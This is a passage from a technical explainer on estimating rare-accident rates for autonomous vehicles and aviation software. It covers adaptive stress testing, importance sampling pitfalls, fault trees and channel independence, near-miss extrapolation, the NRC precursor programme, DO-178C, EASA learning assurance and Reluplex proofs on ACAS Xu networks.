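Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable way a system can fail. Lee and colleagues used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS. The researchers looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

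A search program controlled the random parts of each simulated encounter, mainly how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. It received a reward for a near-collision, a penalty that grew with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, and another that grew as the manoeuvres became less probable. Over about 2,000 attempts per encounter, this pushed the program towards the most likely path to a near-collision.

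The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while plain simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found them in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of the three-aircraft cases, pairs of aircraft exchanged conflicting messages and all three pilots received an instruction to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft kept getting closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this rare problem and were working on it.

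The program's simulations helped the developers find faults, but the 18% is not a collision rate, because the program chose the pilots' actions and the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble. To compare risk, the developers had separate estimates that MIT Lincoln Laboratory made from large sets of simulated encounters. In the largest set, of 75 million, the probability of a near-collision was 3.6 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 4.4 in 10,000 with TCAS.

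A search that finds nothing does not prove a system is safe. In the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried these searches on much more reliable driving software, a commercial self-driving truck system. In the simulation, a car cut in front of the truck while sensor errors gave the truck a false position for the car. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 plain runs. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but nearly all followed a similar pattern. A diffusion model, which learned to generate dangerous sensor errors, caused collisions in only 3.1% of runs, but these were more varied and more probable. The truck could have avoided five of these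 nine collisions by braking.

The best evidence of how often the truck would crash is the 2,000 plain runs. By the 3/t rule, they put the rate below about one in 670 for this manoeuvre and this model of sensor error. Neither percentage is an estimate of that rate.

### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can write test scenarios from a description, so engineers don't have to specify every movement. In *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), a small language model plans the movements of two cars around the car being tested. A stronger model gives it advice when crashes are no longer becoming more frequent or happening sooner. The system caused a crash in 91% of its scenarios, compared with 79% for a genetic search and 64% for an earlier language-model method.

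A crash is more useful to engineers if the tested car could have avoided it. Ghazal and colleagues classed 60% of their crashes as avoidable, using a rough rule based on braking distance and free space. The share was 40% at a top speed of 60 miles per hour and 80% at 48. They used one highway map in sunny weather, and the car in the main comparison ran on the simulator's built-in autopilot, which is probably far easier to make crash than a commercial system.

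*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses a language model only to draft each scenario in a formal language. Conventional software then checks the draft and works out the vehicles' movements. Independent checks found that 203 of the 204 scenarios the software accepted were valid.

Developers can also use generated scenarios to improve a driving system. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports training two driving models on dangerous scenes designed around their weaknesses. Their collision rates in separate tests of dangerous situations fell from 28.0% to 12.2% and from 37.5% to 19.2%, and their ordinary driving changed little. This is good evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't show that either model would crash half as often on the road, because the tests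 do not contain dangerous situations in realistic proportions.

To use generated scenarios as evidence about a crash rate, a company would also have to estimate how often each one occurs on real roads. It could look for similar events in its road recordings, though the rarest scenarios may not appear there.

### What a coverage figure means

Scenario coverage is the share of situations in a defined set that a company's tests include. The formal-language method produced valid scenarios for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation, or 69% coverage. Covering all 16 would still have left gaps, because the set included only the NHTSA types that the public driving data could represent.

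High coverage does not imply low risk. Suppose the taxi company divides its operating conditions into 1,000 categories and tests 990 of them. Its coverage is 99%, but the ten untested categories might include pedestrians crossing in heavy rain at night and account for half of all fatal crashes. Risk depends on how often each situation arises and how often the taxi mishandles it, and coverage measures neither. Passing one test in each category also proves little, since a taxi that fails half the time would still pass half of those tests.

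The figure also depends on how the company defines the set. Ten conditions with five values each, such as five levels of rain and five speeds, make about 9.8 million combinations. A hundred well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, which gives 100% "pairwise" coverage, but they leave more than 99.99% of the full combinations untested.

Low coverage is more informative, because it shows where evidence is missing. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers are supposed to look for the unknown hazardous ones and deal with them. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) used language models to look for such scenarios for a simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles. The robot failed more often in the generated layouts than in random ones,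 particularly when obstacles crowded its starting point. Developers can include such results in a safety case as examples of hazards they found, but the results do not give a failure rate.

### Failures that the sampling misses

Importance sampling can give a precise but badly wrong estimate if a taxi can fail in more than one way. Suppose a taxi brakes too late for pedestrians who step out from behind vans, which causes a collision on 2 trips in 10 million. It also fails to recognise people lying in the road, which causes a collision on another 8 in 10 million, for a total of one in a million. The engineers know only about the first failure, so in their altered traffic the taxi hits a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van on one trip in ten, but hits a person lying in the road on only one trip in a million.

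After 10,000 trips, there is a 99% chance that the engineers will have seen only van collisions. They would then estimate the total at 2 in 10 million, with a standard error of about 3%, although the true figure is five times higher. In the other 1% of cases, they would usually see one collision with a person lying in the road. Its weight of 0.8 would raise their estimate to about 80 times the true figure.

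The method is still unbiased in this example, because the rare overestimates balance the common underestimates on average, but a regulator who sees only one estimate will probably see one that is too low. If the altered traffic never included people lying in the road, even the average would be too low. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* warns that importance sampling can do worse than plain simulation when a rare event has more than one most likely form. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem, which it calls "under-coverage", in estimates of rare language-model outputs.

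Feng and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. When their network trained on traffic that it controlled, it could avoid crashes that were hard to estimate, and the resulting crash rate was too low. They solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule that gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% chance.

Engineers often draw a tenth of the trips from ordinary traffic as a precaution, since this keeps every weight below 10. But it would not have revealed the second fault in the taxi example, because ordinary traffic also triggers that fault less than once in a million trips. It is better to search for failures by several methods and then design the altered traffic around everything they find. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) combines the search and the estimate in one method. Engineers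 can also plant known faults in a copy of the software to test the search. If it finds only seven of ten, it has probably missed some real faults too.

### When the traffic model is wrong

Every weight depends on p(x), the probability of an event in real traffic. Engineers fit that probability to recorded driving, which contains many gentle lane changes but very few of the violent manoeuvres that cause crashes. Errors in this estimate can also multiply: if a crash requires ten unusual decisions in a row, and the model underestimates the probability of each by 20%, the estimated crash rate will be about a ninth of the true rate (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11).

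The model can also make failures look too likely. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found involved a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards another aircraft. The simulator left out the early warning of nearby traffic that real pilots get, so these manoeuvres are even rarer than the model predicted.

Aviation has unusually good data for simulating rare failures. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes models of aircraft encounters built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Developers of ACAS X also flew 279 scripted encounters, partly to check their simulations. Aircraft in service broadcast every instruction the system gives pilots, so analysts can keep looking for problems.

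A company with poorer data can use a deliberately pessimistic model. Warner and colleagues assumed sensor errors as large as the truck's specification allowed, and argued that a sensor meeting the specification should do at least as well. Their argument is reasonable for the size of the errors but not necessarily for their pattern, because a small error in the same direction for several seconds could be more dangerous than larger errors that cancel out.

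The company can also recalculate the weights under several plausible traffic models without repeating the simulations. If the estimates range from one to nine crashes per million trips, the regulator can use the highest. Another check is whether the simulated human drivers crash about as often as real ones. Extreme value methods, which extrapolate from near misses, may give better estimates for the rarest manoeuvres.

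### Situations nobody put in the simulator

A crash rate estimated in a simulator covers only the situations the simulator contains, so it cannot set an upper limit on the real-world crash rate. A simulator without smoke, for example, assigns zero probability to every crash in smoke, however many trips it runs. Feng and colleagues varied mainly vehicle movements and road shape, two of the six layers researchers use to describe a driving scene, and left weather for later work.

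Language models may suggest situations that engineers have overlooked, but the suggestions don't show how many are still missing. Road recordings can help with that. Suppose a fleet records 100,000 unusual encounters over 100 million miles, engineers sort them into types, and five types appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical rule, puts the chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new type at about 5 in 100,000. At one unusual encounter per 1,000 miles, that is about one new type every 20 million miles.

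The taxi company could then calculate that encounters of new types would use up its whole allowance of one fatal crash per 100 million miles if one in five of them were fatal. This assumes that the fleet records every unusual encounter, which is doubtful when recording depends on the taxi's own sensors. A taxi that fails to detect a person lying in the road may also fail to record the encounter as unusual.

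## Estimating rare accidents from parts and near misses

A company that cannot observe or simulate enough fatal crashes can try to estimate their rate from events frequent enough to count. It can break an accident into smaller failures and combine their probabilities, or count near misses and estimate how many would have ended in a crash. Both methods rely on an assumption in place of the missing crash data.

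### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an accident and works back to its causes. If any one of several causes is enough, analysts add the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. If several failures must occur together, analysts multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent.

Suppose a taxi has two separate ways of detecting pedestrians. One channel uses cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The taxi fails to stop if both channels miss the pedestrian or if the brakes fail. If each channel misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the brakes fail once in 10 million demands, the tree gives:

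10^-4 × 10^-4 + 10^-7 = 1.1 × 10^-7

Multiplying the two channels' failure rates greatly reduces the testing needed. Showing directly that the channels fail together at most once in 100 million encounters (10^-8) would take 300 million encounters without a joint failure. Showing that each channel fails at most once in 10,000 encounters takes only 30,000 encounters per channel.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as wet snow covering all the sensors. These shared failures have a probability of 0.01 × 10^-4, or one in a million. This is 100 times the figure for independent channels and much larger than the contribution from the brakes. Making each channel ten times more reliable would now make the pair only ten times more reliable, instead of 100 times. Adding a third channel whose sensors the snow also covered would hardly help.

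### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, has built its safety argument on redundancy. Its engineers set out the mathematics in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They aimed for at most one accident caused by a sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Checking that rate directly would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

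They proposed three sensing subsystems that vote, so that the car makes a mistake only if at least two of them do. A subsystem can miss a real danger or report a "ghost" that is not there. If each subsystem makes each kind of mistake with probability at most p, the chance of a mistake by the whole system is at most:

6cp²

The 6 comes from multiplying three possible pairs of subsystems by two kinds of mistake. The number c is the largest factor by which joint failures can exceed the rate that independence would predict. If c is 1, each subsystem is allowed to fail about once in 77,000 hours, so the engineers concluded that about 100,000 examples could be enough instead of a billion.

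However, c may not stay small. If 1% of failures are shared, c is about 0.01/p, which grows as the subsystems improve. The formula then becomes 0.06p, and each subsystem must fail no more than once in 60 million hours.

Mobileye later settled on two channels, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar, and tested each in its own fleet of cars. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) suggests that this could reduce validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. According to a news article carried by MacSurfer, the company calculates that two channels that each make an error less than once in 30,000 hours should fail together less than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion. This assumes that the channels fail independently, which the article questions. The result also depends on the unit of time, since the same calculation in minutes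 gives 54 billion hours. A sound version would have to multiply probabilities per dangerous situation instead.

Mobileye's best argument is that different sensors fail for different physical reasons. Bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects can cause errors in radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the engineers expected it to make cameras miss objects and lidar detect objects that aren't there. This is plausible, but they did not measure c. A person lying in the road might be hard for both channels to detect, because the camera software was trained on few such examples and the lidar software may classify a low shape as part of the road.

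The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, it will rarely miss one, but with three sensors it will brake unnecessarily about three times as often as with a single sensor, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”* (2025).

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

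In a million further tests, six versions never failed and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight versions failed at once. Versions from the two universities failed on some of the same tests. More than one programmer had made the same mistake, for example overlooking one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

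Redundancy still helped a great deal. The published counts imply that an average version failed on about 700 tests in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13, so adding a second version reduced failures about 54-fold. If the versions had failed independently, the expected reduction would have been about 1,900-fold. The programs were short, written by students, and all for one problem, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold everywhere.

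Eckhardt and Lee had offered a general explanation the year before, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a particular input. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs:

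chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, and each channel misses 1% of those and no others. Each channel then misses one pedestrian in 10,000, but both miss the same one with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. This matches the figure in the snow example, although here nothing has disabled both channels.

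Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the second term can be zero or negative. Knight and Leveson's result therefore doesn't refute Mobileye's argument, since its two channels differ far more than two student programs do, but Mobileye has to show that the inputs that are hard for one channel differ from those that are hard for the other.

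### How often neural networks fail together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how far pairs of image-recognition networks share their errors. They used the correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. For two channels with the same small failure probability p:

chance that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.74 on handwritten letters and small photographs. Giving the two networks different designs barely changed it. Giving them different training data reduced it more, from 0.71 to 0.58 for letters. Penalising shared errors during training could lower it below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy then fell from 91% to as low as 72%.

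In the test that came closest to using separate sensors, each network was shown a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.25. With p at one in 10,000, that correlation would make two channels only about four times less likely to fail than one. The figure may not carry over to a car, because these were simple networks that made mistakes on roughly 10% to 30% of images, and real cameras and radar differ more than two views of a digit. But a car company would need a correlation of about one in 10,000 to get the full benefit of multiplying the channels' failure rates. It would also have to prove that the correlation is that low, which Gottschalk and colleagues calculated takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly.

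Language models share errors too, which matters when one model is used to check another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Choosing models from different families may not solve the problem, since it reduced shared error by less than one percentage point in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026).

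### A simple monitor

The second channel can be a runtime monitor instead of another neural network. Zhao and colleagues describe one such monitor, a simple, separate safety system that overrides the learned system's dangerous commands. An accident then happens only when the monitor fails to stop a dangerous command. If the learned system gives one dangerous command every 10,000 miles and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them, the car fails once every 10 million miles. Showing this by road testing alone would take as many miles as it would without separate figures for the two systems. The company would need to see the monitor stop 3,000 dangerous commands without a miss, which would take 30 million miles, and driving that distance without a failure would support the final figure directly.

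If the monitor is simple enough for engineers to check completely, an assessor can instead multiply the chance that the learned system fails by the chance that the monitor contains any fault. Littlewood and Rushby showed this in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). Hard inputs do not invalidate the product, because whether the monitor contains a fault does not depend on the input. If the learned system fails in one dangerous situation in 10,000 and the monitor has a 1% chance of being faulty, both fail in at most one situation in a million. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that a faulty monitor would miss everything the learned system misses.

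The 1% is a judgement about the monitor's design, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence for that judgement. The whole monitor, including its sensors, also has to be free of faults. If it relies on the same camera as the learned system, both will miss a pedestrian the camera fails to capture.

### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, but analysts need a way to measure how close each one came to a crash. One measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A taxi travelling at 10 metres per second, 20 metres behind a stationary car, has a time to collision of two seconds. For paths that cross, analysts often use post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it, and is zero in a collision.

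Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of rare floods, turns these measurements into a crash rate. Analysts choose a threshold, keep only the events beyond it, and fit a curve to show how quickly events become rarer as they become more severe. They then extend the curve to the point of contact. For a high enough threshold, the theory says that the curve should have approximately this form:

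share of near misses that end in contact = (1 + ξd/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here d is the distance from the threshold to contact, σ sets how far beyond the threshold a typical near miss goes, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−d/σ).

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 gaps of less than two seconds per million miles, and σ is 0.2 seconds. The estimate depends heavily on the shape:

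| Shape (ξ) | Near misses per crash | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 1,000,000 | 1 billion |
| 0 | 22,000 | 22 million |
| 0.05 | 3,300 | 3.3 million |

With only 1,000 near misses, an analyst could not rule out any of these three shapes. With 100,000, and a best estimate of zero for the shape, the 95% interval would narrow to roughly 17 to 28 million miles per crash. The fleet would have had only four or five crashes while recording those near misses, so the near misses would give a much more precise estimate than the crashes. But that precision depends on the curve following the same pattern all the way to contact. The estimate also covers crashes of any severity, so the company would still have to estimate what share of them would kill someone.

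Songchitruksa and Tarko compared such estimates with real crash counts in *The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (2006). They measured gaps between vehicles crossing at junctions with traffic lights and predicted the number of right-angle collisions. At seven of 12 junctions, the prediction fell within the confidence interval from the historical crash record. The estimates were very uncertain because the observation periods were short. A simulation suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash counts.

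This is encouraging but modest support. A single junction has few crashes, so its confidence interval is wide and a prediction can easily fall inside it, yet five predictions still fell outside. The study also covered human drivers and ordinary collisions, not automated cars or deaths.

### Precursors in nuclear power

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has analysed near misses for more than 40 years. An expert committee recommended in 1978 that it study possible precursors to accidents, and it set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

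That accident had a clear precursor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve opened and closed nine times in September 1977 and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. A valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island 18 months later, and this time the operators did not realise it until the core was badly damaged.

Plant operators must report certain events to the NRC, and the Idaho National Laboratory screens the reports. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts then take a risk model of the plant, set the equipment that failed to "failed", and calculate the chance that the remaining defences would also have failed, resulting in damage to the reactor core. An event generally counts as a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. The most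 recent significant precursor was at Davis-Besse in 2002, when inspectors found corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel and other problems. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000.

This method uses a fault tree, rather than extending a curve, to work out what else would have had to go wrong, so it has the fault tree's weakness when failures share a cause. But unlike a simple count of near misses, it gives each event its own weight. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts nine precursors among 165 reports from 2024, and a tenth from an inspection. Of the 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, two accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so someone who looked only at the number of events could easily have missed most of the danger.

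Adding up the probabilities gives a rough check on the method. The significant precursors of 1978 and 1979, excluding Three Mile Island, add up to about 0.39 expected core-damage accidents, and one occurred, at Three Mile Island. Those from 1980 to 2024 add up to about 0.06, and no core-damage accidents occurred. The record fits the estimates, but a single accident cannot test them closely, and one event at the Rancho Seco plant in California accounts for 0.3 of the 0.39.

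### Crashes that give no warning

All these methods assume that near misses and accidents have the same causes. This is true of a stuck valve, because the same fault can end harmlessly or in a meltdown depending on what else happens. It is also true of late braking, because a taxi that often stops half a metre from pedestrians will sometimes hit one.

The premise fails when a taxi does not perceive someone at all, because it then drives on at full speed rather than braking late or swerving. Mobileye defines a perception error as one that "inevitably leads to a crash", and such an error has no milder form for analysts to count. If the person steps clear in time, the taxi's log still shows no one on the road.

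Like disengagement counts, near-miss counts include only events that a person or a system noticed. Suppose late braking causes one crash per 22 million miles, as in the middle row of the table, and a blind spot for people lying in the road causes another per 5 million. An estimate based on near misses would still be one crash per 22 million miles, but the true rate would be more than five times as high. An update that made the taxi brake earlier could halve the near misses but still make the taxi more dangerous by creating a new blind spot.

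Cameras at junctions can record close calls that the taxi missed, but only where someone has installed them. The taxi's separate camera and lidar channels provide evidence on every mile. If the camera channel misses a pedestrian but the lidar channel stops the car in time, the log records a disagreement, which engineers can study as one of the two failures needed for a fatal accident. Again, the more errors the channels share, the less these disagreements reveal. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested pairs of classifiers that read the internal states of language models and found that disagreements exposed only about 40% of the more accurate classifier's errors. In the remaining cases, both classifiers were wrong. Likewise, if both of the taxi's channels miss a pedestrian, the log records no disagreement.

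## Evidence from design, training and mathematical proof

If the taxi's camera and lidar channels share a blind spot, an engineer might still find it by reading the training records and noticing, for example, that hardly any of the images show a person lying in the road. Such records are design evidence, which aviation relies on heavily because testing can't show that airliner software meets its required target.

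### DO-178C and the billion-hour claim

Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, sets five levels of rigour according to the harm a failure could cause. Level A covers software whose failure could destroy the aircraft, and level E covers software whose failure would not affect safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives for level A software, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. People independent of the developers must check many of the level A objectives.

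The testing requirements differ by level. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and either the wheels are turning or the pilot has pressed an override. At level C, the tests need only run every line of the code. At level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests.

An assessor needs several premises to conclude from this work that there will be less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. One is that software fails only because somebody made a mistake, which is reasonable because code does not wear out. Another is that the developers did the work, which auditors can check from the records.

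The assessor must also assume that the requirements describe safe behaviour. DO-178C mainly governs whether software meets its requirements, so it offers little protection if they are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. The software did this as its requirements specified.

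The hardest premise to defend is that careful development leaves so few mistakes that they will cause a catastrophe less than once in a billion hours. Nobody has measured the link between careful development and that failure rate. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, plus more independent checking, yet the failures it guards against have to be 100 times rarer.

Defenders of the standard make a strong case from its service record. According to Levy and Perl, nobody has attributed a commercial aircraft crash to a failure in software developed and certified under DO-178. If airliners have flown a billion hours on such software, the 3/t rule puts the rate of these crashes below three per billion hours, with 95% confidence. That limit covers all the software on an aircraft and is well within the allowance of 100 per billion hours for all its systems.

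But the record excludes the 737 MAX crashes, because the software met its requirements. It also excludes a 2008 Qantas flight on which an Airbus A330's flight computers mishandled false sensor readings and pitched the nose down twice. More than 100 people were hurt, but the aircraft landed safely. There is also no comparison group of airliners with carelessly written software, so nobody can tell how much of the record is due to the standard and how much to backup systems and pilots.

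The record could still supply the prior confidence that a Bayesian calculation needs, though not for learned software, which has no such record. Suppose 300 separately developed programs had each flown 100 million hours without causing a crash. An assessor could then be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such programs have a fault serious enough to show up in that time. A new program built in the same way would start with strong evidence against faults that cause a crash at least once every 30 million hours or so, but not against rarer ones.

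### Learning assurance

Some of DO-178C's checks also don't work for machine learning software. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input activates all the neurons to some degree. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", a set of checks on the data, the training and the finished model. Its March 2024 concept paper sets out the steps, which would apply, for example, to a network that finds the runway in camera images.

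The developers first define the aircraft's operating conditions, including measurable ones such as altitude, brightness and camera blur, and how these depend on each other. Experts then review the definition. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that some of these relationships, especially those involving weather, are very hard to define in advance. Their method derives the relationships from recorded data by drawing a region around each recorded set of conditions and joining the regions. The result describes well where a company has evidence, but the aircraft may fly in conditions that the data do not include.

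EASA also wants the data to be complete, meaning that they cover all the operating conditions, and representative, meaning that they do so in the right proportions. Developers can divide the conditions into cells, such as low sun with light rain at 500 feet, and count the images in each. This works for conditions that somebody has listed, but EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background in an image, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

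Developers must also check the labels, which give the runway's position. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a test that relies on those labels can't show that the network's error rate is below one in 1,000, unless somebody re-examines every case where the network's output and the label differ.

The developers use one set of data to train the network, another to choose between versions, and a third only for the final test. EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the others. Read literally, that would allow two video frames from the same landing, a fraction of a second apart, to be split between the training and test sets. The network would then seem to handle new landings better than it does, so a careful assessor would want all the data from a flight kept in one set. If the network fails the final test and the developers change it in response, they may need a new test set.

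During training, the developers record the network's design, the training method and the results. They also check that retraining with slightly different data or a different random starting point gives a similar network. If it doesn't, the good result may have been luck. EASA does not yet accept systems that keep learning in service.

### Will it work on images it has not seen?

EASA then asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how far the error rate in use could exceed the error rate in training. One of the bounds it gives is:

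gap < √( [d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n )

Here n is the number of training images and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the design is. It is the size of the largest set of images that networks of this design could fit however they were labelled.

A simple model with a VC dimension of 1,000, trained on a million images, has a gap of at most 8.7 percentage points between its error rate on those images and its expected error rate on new images from the same source. There is at most a 1% chance that this limit doesn't hold. A large image network could easily have a VC dimension of a million, which raises the limit to 83 points. Lowering it to 0.1 points would take about 17 trillion images. EASA accepts that these bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

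A large test set gives a much tighter limit, because that limit doesn't depend on the network's flexibility. With a million independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the error rates in testing and in use to 0.15 percentage points, with 99% confidence. But this method also counts failures, so it has the same drawbacks as counting miles, including the assumption that the test images are a random sample of what the aircraft's camera will see.

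The developers also have to check the model that will fly. They usually train it on powerful computers and convert it to run on smaller ones, which may mean rounding its numbers or removing some connections. EASA wants them to rerun the test set on the converted model and explain any difference. This is one of the more convincing steps because it compares two models directly and doesn't depend on a theory about rare failures.

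Learning assurance would catch many mistakes, such as missing data and mislabelled images. But nobody knows how often networks that pass all these checks fail in service. EASA's concept paper therefore excludes machine learning from level A and B functions for now. If the same rule applied to cars, it would exclude the taxi's pedestrian detector, whose failure could kill someone.

### The European proposal and the joint standard

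EASA is turning this guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act (EASA, 2026). The comment period closed in March, and EASA had still not issued its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

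EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has. Level 1 systems assist a person, who makes the decisions. Level 2 systems can act automatically, but a person oversees and can override them. Level 3 systems make and carry out decisions with a person monitoring remotely or not involved. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised learning (from labelled examples) and unsupervised learning (from unlabelled ones), according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft extension of the concept paper that explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

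EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its limits are based on how much harm a failure could do, not on how much authority the system has. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a first edition that covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, but only up to assurance level C. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

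| Document | Status | Level of automation | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Published March 2024 | 1 and 2 | Mainly supervised |
| EASA concept paper, proposed issue 3 | Comments closed August 2026 | Adds 3 | Adds reinforcement learning |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Awaiting responses to comments in September 2026 | 1 and 2 | Supervised and unsupervised |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due December 2026 | No limit, but only up to assurance level C | Supervised, with no learning in service |

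The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual products instead of general rules. It agreed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network for suggesting cruising altitudes meets the regulations. The network is a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Bezzecchi and his co-authors, one of whom works for Collins, report that the FAA worries that the joint standard focuses on the development process instead of the finished model. The service record of DO-178C supports trusting a process, but the FAA's concern is reasonable because the processes for developing neural networks have no such record.

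### Proving something about ACAS Xu

Mathematical proof applies to the finished network. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its original logic was a table of more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons, to reproduce it in under three megabytes. Each network takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible instructions: four turns and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The system selects the instruction with the lowest score.

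In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked these networks with a program called Reluplex. One property they proved is that a network never chooses "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. More exactly, the proof covers every case in which:

- the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away
- it is within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction
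- the two aircraft are flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second.

The program searches for an input in this range that would break the property. Each neuron either passes on a positive number or outputs zero. Once each neuron is assigned one of these two cases, the network becomes a set of linear equations that the program can solve. There are 2^300 combinations of cases, more than the atoms in the observable universe, but the program can rule out huge groups of them at once. If no combination allows a violation, the property holds for every input in the range, including untested ones.

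Katz and colleagues proved this property for 42 networks in just under eight hours of computing, or about 11 minutes each. Proving another property for 41 networks took about 110 hours, and the program ran out of time on the other four. The search also found faults in 35 networks, which in some cases gave "clear of conflict" the worst score even though the other aircraft was far away and much slower.

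Levy and Perl put the practical limit of these exact methods at a few thousand neurons, because in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. Newer tools first calculate rough bounds on each neuron's output and split the problem only where those bounds are too loose. They have verified some properties of image networks with millions of parameters, but usually only for tiny changes to one image at a time. The size of network a tool can handle therefore depends heavily on how wide a range of inputs the proof must cover.

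### Does the property capture safety?

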